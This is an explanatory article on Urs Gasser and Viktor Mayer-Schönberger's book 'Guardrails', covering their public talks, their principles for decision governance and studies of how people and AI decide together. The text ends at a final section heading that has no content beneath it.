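# Urs Gasser's talks and interviews on "Guardrails" and human decision-making with AI

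## Who Urs Gasser is and what he means by a guardrail

Urs Gasser is a Swiss legal scholar who studies how societies govern new technologies. He and Viktor Mayer-Schönberger wrote *Guardrails: Guiding Human Decisions in the Age of AI*, which Princeton University Press published in March 2024. Both men have since presented the book in public. People increasingly rely on AI when they make decisions, and Gasser and Mayer-Schönberger think the usual response, more technology, skips the prior question of how a society should shape its members' decisions at all and how much room it should leave them.

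Urs Gasser holds a chair in public policy and technology governance at the Technical University of Munich (TUM) and is dean of its social science school. He was previously a professor at the University of St. Gallen in Switzerland, where he directed the Research Center for Information Law. From 2009 to 2021 he was executive director of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center for Internet & Society, and from 2013 he was also professor of practice at Harvard Law School, according to his TUM profile, *Prof. Dr. Urs Gasser*. His government advisory roles include membership of Chancellor Angela Merkel's Digital Council and the Colombian president's expert commission on AI, and chair of Thailand's international advisory panel on AI, according to his Berkman Klein Center profile, *Urs Gasser*.

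Mayer-Schönberger was professor of internet governance and regulation at Oxford when the book came out. *How to Regulate, or Not Regulate, AI* (2026), which he and Gasser wrote for The Regulatory Review, still lists him in that post. His earlier books include *Delete*, on the value of forgetting in the digital age, and *Framers*, on the mental models people use to make decisions.

### What counts as a guardrail

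The book opens with a midair collision above the German-Swiss border on the night of July 1, 2002. A Russian Tupolev airliner carrying dozens of children and a Boeing freighter were on converging paths at the same altitude. A Swiss air traffic controller told the Tupolev's captain, Alexander Gross, to descend. Just afterwards, the two planes' automatic collision warning systems, which coordinate with each other, signaled the freighter to descend and the Tupolev to climb. The Tupolev's crew debated which instruction to follow. The controller, unaware of the conflicting instruction, repeated his order more urgently, and Gross kept descending. The aircraft collided at about 35,000 feet over the town of Überlingen, killing everyone on both planes.

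In *Guardrails*, Gasser and Mayer-Schönberger (2024) use the warning system as their first example of an outside force "prodding, nudging, or pushing us toward a particular option." They call any such force that comes from society a guardrail. The metaphor is the rail beside a road or around the deck of a boat, which shows where the edge is and makes it harder to step over by accident but, unlike a prison wall, lets a person climb over on purpose. A guardrail in this sense guides a decision but leaves the person to make it.

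The Überlingen crash is an awkward opening for this argument, because the planes would have kept their distance if Gross had obeyed the machine. Airline procedures now require pilots to obey it, even against a human controller. *Guardrails* concedes that the crash seems to support a policy of following machines, but rejects that policy as a general strategy, without claiming that technology guides people badly. It argues that debates over whether a guardrail should be technical or social distract from choosing the qualities it ought to have.

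Guardrails are a very wide category that includes laws, social norms and technologies. A law that makes food companies print nutritional information on the wrapper is a guardrail, though shoppers remain free to buy the chocolate bar. The custom that academic authors disclose their conflicts of interest is a social norm that helps readers judge how far to trust a finding. Technological guardrails include collision warnings and a dating app's recommendation of whom to meet, which the book mentions among the digital tools people consult when they decide. Gasser and Mayer-Schönberger also include the institutions and habits that make a rule work, such as the diagnostic checklists that emergency doctors have internalized.

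### The three points at which guardrails act

The Berkman Klein Center's launch announcement for *Guardrails* described guardrails as acting on three parts of a decision: the information available, the norms for choosing among options, and the consequences that bind people to what they chose.

Guardrails first affect information, which they can add to or hold back. Drug makers must disclose possible side effects, and people who buy insurance must tell the insurer about facts that affect the risk. US disclosure law also limits what company executives may say in public and when. Elon Musk was fined under that law after tweeting in 2018 about taking Tesla private.

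At the second point a person weighs the options. Criminal law forbids extortion and coercion so that people can choose without duress. Countries that permit assisted suicide require several formal steps to confirm that the decision is deliberate. Other guardrails are much lighter. An employer can enroll staff in a retirement savings plan by default and let them opt out, which keeps the same options but changes which one takes effort. *Guardrails* reports a dispute over this practice, known as "nudging". Supporters find it less restrictive than a rule, while critics say it manipulates people who believe they are choosing freely.

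The third point is how binding a choice is. A long commitment offers stability but makes a mistake more harmful, so some laws impose a waiting or cooling-off period, and others let people retract a decision even when that causes trouble for the other side.

*Guardrails* acknowledges that these boundaries blur. Standard procedures shape how a pilot weighs options, but they are also information the pilot reads. A default also gives people some information about how easy each option is. The book keeps the division because even a rough one shows how many places there are to intervene.

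One reason to give others a say in a person's choice is that people care about each other and pass on what they have learned. A more rigorous reason comes from economics, where an "externality" is an effect of a decision on people who did not make it. The book uses the standard example of the used-car market. Buyers can't tell a sound car from a bad one, so they bid less for all of them. Owners of sound cars then stop selling, the share of bad cars rises, and buyers grow even warier. Requiring sellers to disclose past accidents interrupts this spiral and helps honest sellers as much as buyers, while leaving the decision to the buyer. Gasser and Mayer-Schönberger see this as a middle path between leaving individuals entirely alone and controlling them.

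The definition alone does not separate good guardrails from bad ones, so "Guardrails" proposes design principles. The three central ones are that a guardrail should empower individuals, be socially anchored and encourage learning. The book also uses the historian Lorraine Daston's distinction between "thick" rules, which need interpretation and social acceptance and which people can bend to fit a case, and "thin" rules, which are fixed, stepwise instructions that are reliable but hard to adapt. Daston argues that thin rules have long been gaining ground in Western societies, with detailed administrative regulation as one sign. Algorithms are also thin rules, and the book treats their spread as a continuation of that trend.

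### The other kind of guardrail

By 2024 most people who worked with AI used the word differently from Gasser, to mean a technical guardrail, which is a filter, an instruction or a training step that restricts what an AI model puts out. Joanna Bryson of the Hertie School in Berlin reviewed the book for the journal *Science* (Bryson (2024), in *Governing society with flexible AI*). She had expected it to deal at least in part with technical guardrails, but it does not. Her blog post *Guardrails* includes two paragraphs on the difference that *Science* had cut for length.

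She explains there that a large language model predicts text. When it has too little information, it produces random text that reads as confidently as everything else, which people call a hallucination. Guardrails on such a model are any rules that make it less likely to hallucinate or to reproduce biased and objectionable material from its training data. They supply extra context to steer the output, but they can't guarantee success.

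Bryson sees some resemblance between the two senses. Neither kind of guardrail is a wall, and people can climb over the book's guardrails "or even adjust their location." But in the book a person is always deciding, and she calls human agency its core, whereas a chatbot filter acts on the model. The two senses overlap at one point, because a filter that stops a chatbot from answering a medical question also changes what the patient knows when deciding, which is an influence on information by the book's definition. The patient, though, can seldom climb over the filter and almost never move it. Bryson has a similar worry, that companies and sometimes governments are encoding more and more limits in forms that are both digital and inflexible. She considers this "a very bad thing" by the book's requirements. She spoke warmly of the book itself, and Princeton University Press quotes her as never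 having met "so much clarity about the full context of governance."

### What Gasser said before the book

Gasser had written about AI for years. His Harvard profile lists a 2017 article, *A Layered Model for AI Governance*, whose summary describes AI systems as black boxes that developers know far more about than consumers or policymakers do. The problem it describes is the system and who understands it. At that stage, how people make decisions was more Mayer-Schönberger's subject.

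The two subjects came up together in public on May 26, 2021, when Gasser hosted an online conversation about *Framers*, which Mayer-Schönberger had written with Kenneth Cukier and Francis de Véricourt. The Berkman Klein Center's transcript, *Framing Decisions* (2021), is the fullest record of Gasser's own words from these years, although he was there mainly to ask questions. Mayer-Schönberger argued that people see the world through mental models, or frames. A timber farmer sees profit in the same forest that an environmental activist wants to protect. He said behavioral economists concentrate too much on choosing between options, when a better frame would have produced better options to begin with.

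Gasser's questions were about the society around the individual. He told Mayer-Schönberger that policy and institutions seemed "less prominent as a theme" in the book, and asked what conditions would let people explore different frames. He also asked whether societies could handle the friction between competing frames "and not break apart." Later, he asked how to keep the burden of that friction from falling on people who are already disadvantaged. Mayer-Schönberger largely conceded the first point. He said that with age he had become less convinced that individuals would take care of the problem. Europe's data protection law gives people rights, but those rights do little for someone who has to take on Facebook or Google alone.

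With five minutes left, Gasser turned to AI. He recalled the claim in *Framers* that AI would not take over the ability to frame any time soon, and added that technology can also be "an enabler". Mayer-Schönberger responded by describing a division of labor. His example was a Boston brain surgeon who gains options by rehearsing an operation on a computer model and trying different approaches. He called technology that imposes a mental model on its users "terribly limiting". Much of *Guardrails*, their joint book three years later, is already here in outline, including the question about institutions.

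Gasser next spoke more generally, without discussing AI or guardrails, in *What does society need from us?* (2022), an interview with his new university, TUM. He said that engineers need to see their technologies in a "social, political, economic and ethical context" if those technologies are to succeed and do good. He also described how badly the timetables of science and politics had matched during the pandemic.

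At New York University's Digital Vision Forum on September 22, 2023, South Korea's president, Yoon Suk-yeol, and the AI researcher Yann LeCun were among those who stressed the importance of guardrails for the AI age (TUM, 2023). Gasser sat on a panel on global AI governance with the philosophers Shannon Vallor and Luciano Floridi, among others. TUM's notice gives the panel's topic and members but doesn't report anything Gasser said, so it is not evidence of his position.

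In 2024, Gasser proposed decisions as a new object of regulation. According to the launch announcement, regulators first worried about who controls networks, then about who controls data, and should now turn to how decisions come about and who or what makes them. Gasser and his co-author call this "decision governance". In the 2022 interview, he had already expressed the general view that technology needs a social setting, but he did not name a specific thing for society to govern or use a vocabulary that put food labels and algorithms in the same category.

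### The public appearances

Gasser launched the book at Harvard on March 5, 2024, the date the host gave in *A Conversation with Urs Gasser featuring Bruce Schneier* (2024), and at New York University three days later, as The GovLab announced in *Guardrails* (2024). His co-author, Mayer-Schönberger, then appeared without him in a webinar that the Digital Trade & Data Governance Hub advertised in *Discussion of the new book "Guardrails"* (2024); in a members' call that Janus Boye hosted and summarized; and in a podcast episode, *Guardrails for the Future of AI with Viktor Mayer-Schönberger* (2024). Mayer-Schönberger's remarks about their book are not automatically Gasser's views. In the table, which runs to August 2024, only the records of 2021 and 2022 contain Gasser's own words, and both predate the book.

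| Date | Place or programme | Which author spoke | Who else took part | Record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 26, 2021 | Berkman Klein Center, online, on *Framers* | Mayer-Schönberger, with Gasser as host | Malavika Jayaram, Sabelo Mhlambi | Full transcript; Gasser's own words |
| February 9, 2022 | TUM interview | Gasser | TUM's interviewer | Published interview; Gasser's own words |
| September 22, 2023 | Digital Vision Forum, New York University | Gasser | S. Matthew Liao (moderator), Shannon Vallor, Luciano Floridi, Stefaan Verhulst, Kyunghyun Cho | Short notice, no quotations |
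| March 5, 2024 | Harvard launch, in person and online | Gasser | Lis Sylvan, Bruce Schneier | Announcements |
| March 8, 2024 | New York University | Gasser | Stefaan Verhulst, Julia Stoyanovich | Announcement |
| May 2, 2024 | George Washington University webinar | Mayer-Schönberger | Susan Aaronson | Announcement |
| 2024 | Members' call | Mayer-Schönberger | Janus Boye | Written summary and recording |
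| August 22, 2024 | DataFramed podcast, episode 237 | Mayer-Schönberger | The podcast's host | Audio, 50 minutes |

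## The March 2024 launch talks: AI as an aid to human judgment or a replacement for it

Gasser presented the book twice in its first week. At Harvard he appeared with Lis Sylvan and the security technologist Bruce Schneier. *A Conversation with Urs Gasser featuring Bruce Schneier*, the host's note, lists Schneier as the respondent. The GovLab scheduled the second event for three days later at New York University. Gasser was to give a presentation, then talk with The GovLab's co-founder Stefaan Verhulst and with Julia Stoyanovich, director of the university's Center for Responsible AI, before questions from the audience.

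Only the announcements of these two events survive. They include nothing Gasser said at the events and no objections from Schneier or Stoyanovich. Experientia, a design consultancy, linked to an interview with both authors in its notice of the book but did not quote the interview. The closest thing to a text of the talks is a long passage that appears almost word for word in both the Harvard and New York announcements. This repetition suggests that the passage came from the authors or their publisher rather than from either host.

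### From networks to data to decisions

The shared passage links each stage, from networks to data to decisions, to where power lay at the time. In the network stage, people argued about who had connectivity, who controlled the bottlenecks, and which interactions the network would allow. Mayer-Schönberger gave the same history in the members' call that Boye summarized, placing this stage in the late 1990s, when people disputed who owned the routers and the important domain names.

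Attention then moved to who may collect data, what patterns appear only in huge collections of it, and what machines will learn from it. "Those who have much data have much power," Mayer-Schönberger said on the call. He described the European Union's Digital Markets Act, which sets rules for the largest online platforms, as almost entirely a law about data.

Gasser and Mayer-Schönberger think this focus is now "mistaken, or at least dangerously incomplete", in the words of the Berkman Klein Center announcement. They think AI's real promise is better decisions, not better access to insights. A bank, for instance, buys a scoring model to lend to the right people, and it cares about the patterns in its data only as far as they help it do so.

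The next claim is that the more people learn about the flaws in their own judgment, and the more they see of what machine learning can do, the more tempted they are to let the machine decide. Franklin Berkey (2024), a physician who reviewed the book for the journal *Family Medicine*, began with two studies of such flaws in tired doctors. Surgeons schedule fewer patients for operations near the end of a shift, and office physicians order fewer tests as the day goes on. Gasser and Mayer-Schönberger agree that human judgment is flawed, and write in the book that people cannot switch their cognitive biases off at will, but they reject the idea that the remedy is to hand decisions to a machine that never tires. Princeton University Press describes the book as a challenge to the notion that technology should step in where human decision-making fails.

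The question then becomes who decides, and the two authors think societies are "conceptually ill prepared" for it. They offer four design principles and suggest that the innovation most needed is "less technical than social". (Self-restraint, the subject of the book's seventh chapter, is probably the fourth, after the three central ones.)

Calling the focus on data rules incomplete is easier to defend than calling it mistaken. Europe's General Data Protection Regulation is a data law, but since 2018 it has also restricted decisions made by a machine alone when they have legal or similarly serious effects. Bad data also leads to bad decisions, whether a person or a machine has the final say. But data rules don't settle how much weight to give a prediction from a lawful system, and "decision governance" is a reasonable name for that missing part. The argument is weaker where it moves from temptation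 to danger, because people being tempted to delegate decisions doesn't show that delegating is wrong. To show that, Gasser and Mayer-Schönberger need to explain what people lose when the machine takes over.

### Informing a decision and taking it over

A machine's output can inform a person's decision or determine it. *Guardrails* presents the first use favorably. It describes better conditions for decision-making thanks to digital tools such as search engines, forecasts of how a virus will spread, and software that detects credit card fraud from small anomalies.

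Some delegation is also hard to object to, so the objection can't be to all delegation. Boye's summary of the members' call gives anti-lock brakes as an example of human versus machine decisions. The system keeps the wheels from locking, which few drivers could do as well by foot, and hardly anyone wants that task back. The driver has already decided to stop, and the machine carries out part of that decision.

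Soma Fuxreiter (2024), in a review for the Center for Digital Action, reports that *Guardrails* disputes the apparently obvious solution to misinformation, an AI filter that removes false information. The book argues that better decisions need more options, and that such a filter would leave society less adaptable and less resilient because AI works well only if people are content for things to stay as they have always been. Berkey adds, also from the book, that machines have continual trouble with social context and shifting norms, and that Facebook has had to supplement its algorithms with 15,000 human moderators. Those moderators also remove options, so the objection about fewer options applies to any filter, and only the one about context is specific to machines.

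In another arrangement, the machine formally only informs a person's decision, but in practice the person approves whatever it proposes. Mayer-Schönberger said on the call that he feared humans would stop questioning the machine and become, in Boye's words, "mere automatons pressing the button". The machine then effectively makes the decision, while the person remains responsible for it.

### A mortgage application, decided both ways

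In the book's example of a machine's decision going wrong, a lender refused a mortgage to a Black couple with six-figure salaries and very good credit scores. Kirkus Reviews (2023) describes this as an algorithm rejecting applications because the applicants were Black. But according to the book's notes, the company's spokesperson denied that race was a factor, and the couple eventually got the mortgage with help from a real estate agent and an employer.

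An investigation by the news outlet The Markup, which the book cites, found that lenders were 80 percent more likely to turn down Black applicants than white applicants with similar finances. Both staff and software play a part in lenders' decisions, so the figure does not measure the bias of the software alone. The authors' explanation, which Berkey sums up as "bias in, bias out," is that a model trained on past decisions absorbs the prejudices of the people who made them.

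Suppose a bank's model estimates an 8 percent chance that an applicant will default, and the bank's limit is 5 percent. If the model decides, it refuses the applicant without anyone at the bank looking at the file, and the bank will never find out whether this person would have repaid. Because refused applicants leave no record of repayment, the model's next version learns from data that the earlier version has already filtered. Berkey reports the authors' conclusion that AI begins to learn from its own decisions, which magnifies bias and limits innovation.

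In the other arrangement, a loan officer receives the 8 percent figure and the factors that raised it. The officer sees that contract work counted against the applicant, calls the employer, learns that the contract has run for six years, and approves the loan. If the applicant repays, the bank has evidence that its model overestimates the risk of lending to contract workers.

For this to work, the officer has to be able to see why the model produced its figure. Kirkus Reviews reports that the authors are wary of "black boxes" and want designers to be able to explain exactly what happens inside one. The book also cites a more modest method, the counterfactual explanation, which Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Chris Russell proposed in 2018. The lender tells a refused applicant what small change would have reversed the result, such as an income higher by a certain amount, without explaining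 how the model works internally.

A prejudiced loan officer could undermine the second arrangement by refusing people whom the model would have accepted, as human lenders have often done. The book's notes cite a review of racial discrimination in American housing and mortgage lending that goes back to 1976, and a 2004 paper on the role of credit scoring in increasing homeownership among underserved groups. The bank also doesn't strictly need an officer to escape the feedback loop. It could lend to a few randomly chosen applicants above the 5 percent limit and see who repays. The mortgage case is therefore a better argument for letting a lender discover and correct its errors than for putting a person in charge of every loan.

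### How well people and AI decide together

Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone tested whether a person working with AI does better than either would alone, which is the hope behind using AI as an adviser. Their meta-analysis, *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024), covered 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023, each of which measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, people with AI outperformed people without it by 0.64 standard deviations, but the combination did 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever of the two was better alone.

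Adding the AI helped when people were better than it at the task. In an experiment on identifying birds in photographs, people were right 81 percent of the time and the AI 73 percent, but together they reached 90 percent. When the AI was better, adding a person usually hurt. In an experiment on spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI scored 73 percent and people 55 percent, but together they scored 69 percent. This is probably because people who are good at a task can also tell when the AI is wrong, while people who are bad at it overrule it when it is right. The losses were in tasks that involved making a decision, and the results were significantly better in tasks that involved creating something, such as a text.

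Ethan Goh and colleagues found a similar pattern among doctors in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (2024). They randomly assigned 50 physicians to diagnose written cases using either the usual reference sources alone or those sources plus GPT-4. The median scores were 74 percent without the model and 76 percent with it, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. GPT-4 alone scored about 16 percentage points higher than the doctors who didn't have access to it.

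These results support half of the launch argument, that AI improves decisions compared with those an unaided person makes. They don't support keeping a person in charge for the sake of accuracy on tasks where the machine is already more accurate. The systems in these experiments are also old by now, and better ones will have increased the number of such tasks.

The experiments leave out much of what worries Gasser and Mayer-Schönberger. They compare single answers with a known correct one, usually within an hour or so. A bank can't check whether an applicant it turned away would have repaid the loan. Gasser and Mayer-Schönberger may also be right to worry that a society that delegates its decisions becomes worse at noticing that its circumstances have changed, but no short experiment can show whether it does.

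### When the machine is better

A German-language white paper from FHNW, a Swiss university of applied sciences, says that if AI always made the right decision, the quality of decisions would be no reason against automation. According to the paper, the problem arises when AI falls short of that and still makes the decisions, while people have to monitor it, check its decisions or take responsibility for them. The paper calls this the "leftover" role and says people are not suited to it.

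In their book, Gasser and Mayer-Schönberger grant that technology can guide people well, so they can't base their case on human accuracy, and they don't try to. One of their remaining arguments concerns change. A model that learns from past decisions may predict better than any person today and still hold a society to its old patterns. This argument holds even if the machine is more accurate, but only if it mostly repeats what was rewarded in the past. Much of the criticism would not apply to a system that tried new options and learned from the results.

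Their other reason is that decisions are "expressions of human agency", the ability to influence one's own existence. "Human agency makes us matter," they write, and without it people would have no motive to act. They leave aside whether free will is real and treat agency as something people experience. On this view, even a machine that reliably chose a better career for someone would take away some of that person's agency, so this reason does not depend on accuracy.

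This is persuasive for choosing a career or quitting smoking, because the person who chooses also lives with most of the result. With the mortgage, the bank decides and the applicant bears the consequences, so protecting the loan officer's agency does little for the applicant's, beyond providing someone to persuade. The midair collision at the start of the book is an even harder case for the argument. Pilots have since lost the freedom to follow a controller over the warning system, and Gasser and Mayer-Schönberger do not propose restoring it. The value of deciding for oneself is a good reason to accept a worse decision when the person deciding bears the consequences, but a much weaker one when passengers bear them.

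## The 2024 interviews and talks: principles that keep choice, learning and reversal open

Gasser and Mayer-Schönberger don't base their argument on human accuracy, so much depends on their design principles, which Mayer-Schönberger explained in the 2024 members' call. Boye's summary of that call includes some of his own reading of the book, so it is a better guide to the ideas than to Mayer-Schönberger's exact words.

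The chapter on the principles opens with Robert Falcon Scott's attempt to reach the South Pole first. Roald Amundsen got there a month earlier and returned safely, while Scott and his companions died. Boye reports that social guardrails had shaped the decisions that killed them. So a custom can be a bad guardrail even though a society produced it. Boye adds that the authors don't count consistency or coherence among the key qualities of a guardrail. This fits the example, since an expedition can follow its customs consistently and still end in disaster.

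### The three principles and the fourth

Individual empowerment means helping people become better at deciding, and it rules out a machine or a community second-guessing what is best for them. A nutrition label fits this principle because it teaches shoppers something they can use again, which hiding the sugary products would not do. The retirement plan that enrolls staff by default is harder to judge, because employees can still opt out but those who never think about it learn nothing about saving.

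Social anchoring means that guardrails come out of public discussion, particularly in democracies, and that people also apply and enforce them together. Bryson treats this as a question of legitimacy. The principle rules out limits that a company writes alone and builds into its product. Wikipedia, one of the book's case studies, offers an alternative. In 2012, the volunteer editors who had to follow the site's style rules were arguing over whether to write "the Beatles" or "The Beatles" in the middle of a sentence, and they took the dispute to Wikipedia's own mediation process.

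Informal norms alone can fail, as they did in LambdaMOO, an early text-based virtual world. In March 1993 one user exploited a weakness in the software to take control of other people's characters and make them perform sexual acts for hours. Gasser and Mayer-Schönberger write that most users had followed shared norms, but that nobody had written them down and the community had no formal way to penalize anyone. They propose combining formal and informal guardrails. Boye says they use the founding of ICANN, which coordinates internet domain names, to argue that the two kinds last longer when they reinforce each other.

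The learning principle requires that people can see how decisions turn out, improve on them and pass the lesson on. It rules out arrangements in which mistakes leave no trace. The book's account of eBay is a good example. In the site's early years, sellers often gave buyers a high rating before the transaction was complete. Researchers found that buyers saw the early rating as a gift and felt they should give a high one in return, so the ratings partly measured politeness. eBay then changed the system, which it could do because the pattern was visible in the ratings and nothing tied the company to its first design.

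Those two conditions are transparency and reversibility. People can't learn from a decision if they never find out how it went, and the lesson is of little use if they can't change course. Mayer-Schönberger told Boye's members that transparency is a precondition for some of the other principles, and illustrated it with Spotify and science. Buyers lacked that transparency in the Volkswagen scandal, which the book describes for a different reason. The company had installed software in more than ten million cars to cheat emissions tests, and people who chose those cars for being clean had no way to discover their mistake until the US Environmental Protection Agency exposed the scheme in 2015.

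The book has a chapter on incomplete information and irreversibility, although reversibility is not on Boye's list of principles. *Guardrails* starts from the view that the world is becoming more volatile and uncertain, so a society will often need to undo its decisions. The guardrails should also be open to change. In her review for the *Frankfurter Allgemeine Zeitung*, Manuela Lenzen picks out the monastic rule of Saint Benedict as an example of a successful guardrail, because Benedict invited anyone who found a provision unsuitable to propose a better one.

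The fourth principle in the Berkman Klein Center's launch announcement is probably self-restraint, because the book's first chapter lists three design rules for chapter 6 and then an "important, perhaps crucial, constraint" for chapter 7, which is titled "Self-Restraint". Flexible rules need this constraint because they tend to grow. As Lenzen explains, a rule meant to suit every context collects so many exceptions that everyone can find one to invoke and nobody understands the whole. A rule that ignores context is no better. Self-restraint means that the people who make and apply rules hold back and don't try to settle every case in advance.

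Lenzen observes that the authors put very different things under this heading. They discuss how far judges should go in interpreting the law. They also cite Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who in 1983 decided that a computer's warning of incoming American missiles was a false alarm. His case is a useful contrast to the Überlingen collision.

### Brakes, speed limits and a flight booking

Mayer-Schönberger said on the call that individuals should always have the opportunity to decide, even against the guidelines. His example of a guardrail that goes too far was a chip that holds a car to the speed limit, because the driver can't speed up to get an injured passenger to a hospital. He prefers something less intrusive, and EU law has required such a system in new cars since July 2024. It detects the speed limit and either warns the driver or eases off the power, and the driver can override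 it by pressing the accelerator.

Anti-lock brakes suggest that "always" is too strong, since a driver can't normally overrule them during an emergency stop. But they only carry out the driver's decision to stop, whereas the speed chip enforces an aim that the driver may not share. Still, speeding endangers people who had no part in the driver's choice, and Gasser and Mayer-Schönberger accept harm to others as a reason for guardrails. Mayer-Schönberger's position would be stronger if he explained why a warning is enough when a driver who ignores it may kill someone.

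Gasser's example of reversibility was consumer protection law. Boye's summary mentions an EU rule that lets people cancel a flight within 24 hours of booking for a full refund, but that rule is American. The US Department of Transportation requires airlines either to hold a fare for 24 hours without payment or to let customers cancel without penalty for 24 hours, if they book at least a week before departure. The EU had no such general right in 2024. Its Consumer Rights Directive gives people 14 days to withdraw from most online purchases, but exempts passenger transport from that right.

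The European rule for goods is also the better example of learning. A traveler who cancels within a day has usually noticed a wrong date or found a cheaper fare, but knows no more about the trip itself. Someone who returns a pair of shoes after trying them on has seen how the decision turned out. People learn most from a right to reverse a decision when it lasts until the results begin to show. Many important decisions, such as surgery or a prison sentence, can't be undone by the time their results appear, so the lesson can help only the next person.

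### When people lose the skill to decide

Having a choice also means little to people who have lost the skill to exercise it. Mayer-Schönberger's example was a Korean airliner that, in Boye's words, "crashed on autoland" because the pilots had forgotten how to land manually. Boye doesn't name the flight, but the closest match is Asiana Airlines Flight 214, which struck a seawall short of the runway at San Francisco on July 6, 2013, killing three of the 307 people on board.

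The crew of that plane was making a visual approach, not using autoland, and the radio beam that normally guides aircraft down to the runway was out of service. The pilot at the controls unintentionally turned off the automatic speed control, and the crew noticed too late that the plane was flying too low and too slowly. The US National Transportation Safety Board (2014) blamed the crew's handling of the descent and poor monitoring of airspeed. It listed the complexity of the automation and the pilot's inadequate training in visual approaches among the contributing factors. It also found that Asiana encouraged pilots to use all available automation and did not encourage them to fly by hand on regular flights.

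The accident therefore supports a narrower claim than the one in Boye's summary, which is that losing a skill to a machine becomes dangerous when people sometimes have to do the task themselves. The pilot was still training on the Boeing 777, so "unlearned" is not quite accurate, and confusion about what the automation was doing mattered as much as rusty skills. But the airline had left its pilots with little practice at flying without part of the equipment.

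Researchers have since measured this kind of loss among doctors. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Krzysztof Budzyń, Marcin Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centers that introduced AI to help doctors spot growths in the bowel. They compared colonoscopies done without the AI, 795 in the three months before the centers adopted it and 648 in the three months after. The share in which doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, fell from 28.4 to 22.4 percent. The decline is more striking because the doctors were experienced. But the researchers did not assign patients at random, so a change in the patients or in the doctors' workload could explain some of the drop.

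In *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning*, Hamsa Bastani, Osbert Bastani and colleagues (2025) report a randomized experiment with nearly a thousand high school students in Turkey. Some students practiced mathematics with an ordinary chatbot based on GPT-4, some with a tutoring version instructed to withhold the answer and give hints that teachers had helped design, and some without AI. During practice, students with the ordinary chatbot scored 48 percent higher than those without AI, and students with the tutoring version scored 127 percent higher. On a later exam taken without help, students who had used the ordinary chatbot scored 17 percent lower than those who had practiced without AI, while students who had used the tutoring version did about as well as those who had practiced without AI.

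The instructions in the tutoring version are a technical guardrail, but they supported individual empowerment because the student still had to work out the answer. They prevented the harm but produced no lasting gain, at least on this exam. The experiment supports the authors' view that a guardrail's design matters more than whether it is technical or social.

Elizabeth DeNoma (2024), reviewing the book for Shelf Awareness, quotes Gasser and Mayer-Schönberger as warning that "letting technology do the work" could also erode people's ability to judge whether information is true. The studies of doctors and students make this loss more plausible. But a society could still adapt well if individuals had fewer skills, as long as enough people kept the ones needed in an emergency.

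### Rigid rules and technical fixes

Gasser argued against rigid rules in *Governing AI With Intelligence* (2024), an essay for the magazine *Issues in Science and Technology*. He says that AI is changing quickly, that there is little evidence about which rules produce which results, and that "we often don't know enough about tomorrow to make lasting decisions today." He therefore recommends "tentative governance", in which rules leave room for exploration. He wants institutions to be able to update a rule easily, and to revise it heavily or revoke it once it no longer works. He also wants them to set up controlled experiments in which they lift certain rules so that developers can test new applications.

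The essay is about rules for the people who build and use AI, whereas the book is about influences on anyone who makes a decision. Gasser carries the learning principle and reversibility over from the book to the essay. He is less explicit there about individual choice, although he lists among AI's risks that it might shrink "the sphere of human agency".

Gasser supports some fixed rules. "Bans and red lines are needed," he said in TUM's interview *ChatGPT makes up everything, every single word*, citing systems that assess citizens' social behavior and real-time facial recognition in public spaces. He also said that laws should leave people free to develop new technologies, and that a society has to negotiate democratically when to intervene, which takes time. His red lines are compatible with his principles if the practices they forbid would be hard to reverse. People who know that the state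 is scoring their behavior may stop objecting to the scoring, and society then loses the criticism it needs to correct the mistake. Gasser does not spell out this argument in the interview, and without something like it he has no clear test for when a rule should be permanent.

In the book, Gasser and Mayer-Schönberger acknowledge that rigid, detailed rules bring predictability and lower risk, but leave less discretion. A company deciding whether to spend years on a medical device wants to know what the law will require when the device is finished. Frequent revision also favors those who have the resources to take part in every round. According to Lenzen, they accept that constant readjustment is laborious but think it is worth the effort in the long run.

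The authors object to purely technical fixes partly because these tend to be rigid too. They give the example of the smart contract, a program that carries out an agreement automatically when certain conditions are met. Suppose a tenant's payment arrives a day late because of a bank's error. A landlord could excuse the delay, but a smart contract that controls the lock would keep the tenant out unless its programmer had anticipated that case.

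They do want technology to support institutions that already work. The book discusses Creative Commons, whose standard licenses let authors and artists choose how others may use their work. Each license exists as a legal text, a plain summary and code that search engines can read, and the organization has revised the texts several times. This technical tool leaves the choice with the creator and has improved with experience. It is less reversible, because creators can't withdraw permission from people who already rely on it.

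Most of this criticism of technical fixes comes from the jointly written book. In his own essay, Gasser instead calls for investment in people. He wants AI literacy and technical assistance for the hospitals, banks and other organizations that must turn general principles into daily practice, and says that such capacities are often as important as the policy choices.

### Are the principles too abstract?

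In its description of the 2024 podcast episode with Mayer-Schönberger, *Guardrails for the Future of AI*, DataCamp asks how to create systems that guide decisions "without stifling creativity or flexibility". Some reviewers thought the book left that question partly open. Lenzen praised it for covering a neglected level between individual psychology and formal law, but found it a little abstract on how to put the flexible guardrails into practice. Kirkus Reviews warned that it would disappoint readers expecting a one-size-fits-all model of regulation, and called it dense and written for academics.

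Gasser and Mayer-Schönberger say in their first chapter that they are not offering a detailed blueprint. They compare themselves to a driver who has to know the destination, and whether speed, safety or cost matters most, before starting the engine. Gasser's essay adds a practical reason against a single model. Rules depend on the institutions and culture around them, so a country can't simply copy another's. That is a fair answer to Kirkus, but it doesn't help someone who accepts the principles and has to write a rule.

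The book's four case studies come closer to helping. Besides Wikipedia, they cover teams that respond to computer security emergencies, the management of the Volta river basin that Ghana and Burkina Faso share, and the Global Network Initiative, in which internet companies work with outside groups on how to handle government demands that threaten users' rights. These are real institutions that others could imitate, but they took years of negotiation among people who had reasons to cooperate. A regulator facing an unwilling company can't count on that cooperation.

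The principles can also conflict, which is a harder problem. If a parliament debated the speed chip at length and voted to make it compulsory, the chip would be socially anchored but would still take the decision away from the driver. Mayer-Schönberger's statement that individuals should always be able to decide implies that empowerment takes priority. But then a society could never choose, however carefully, to close off an option, and Gasser's red lines close off options for people who would like to use the forbidden systems.

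## From late 2024 to November 2026: applying the principles to AI regulation

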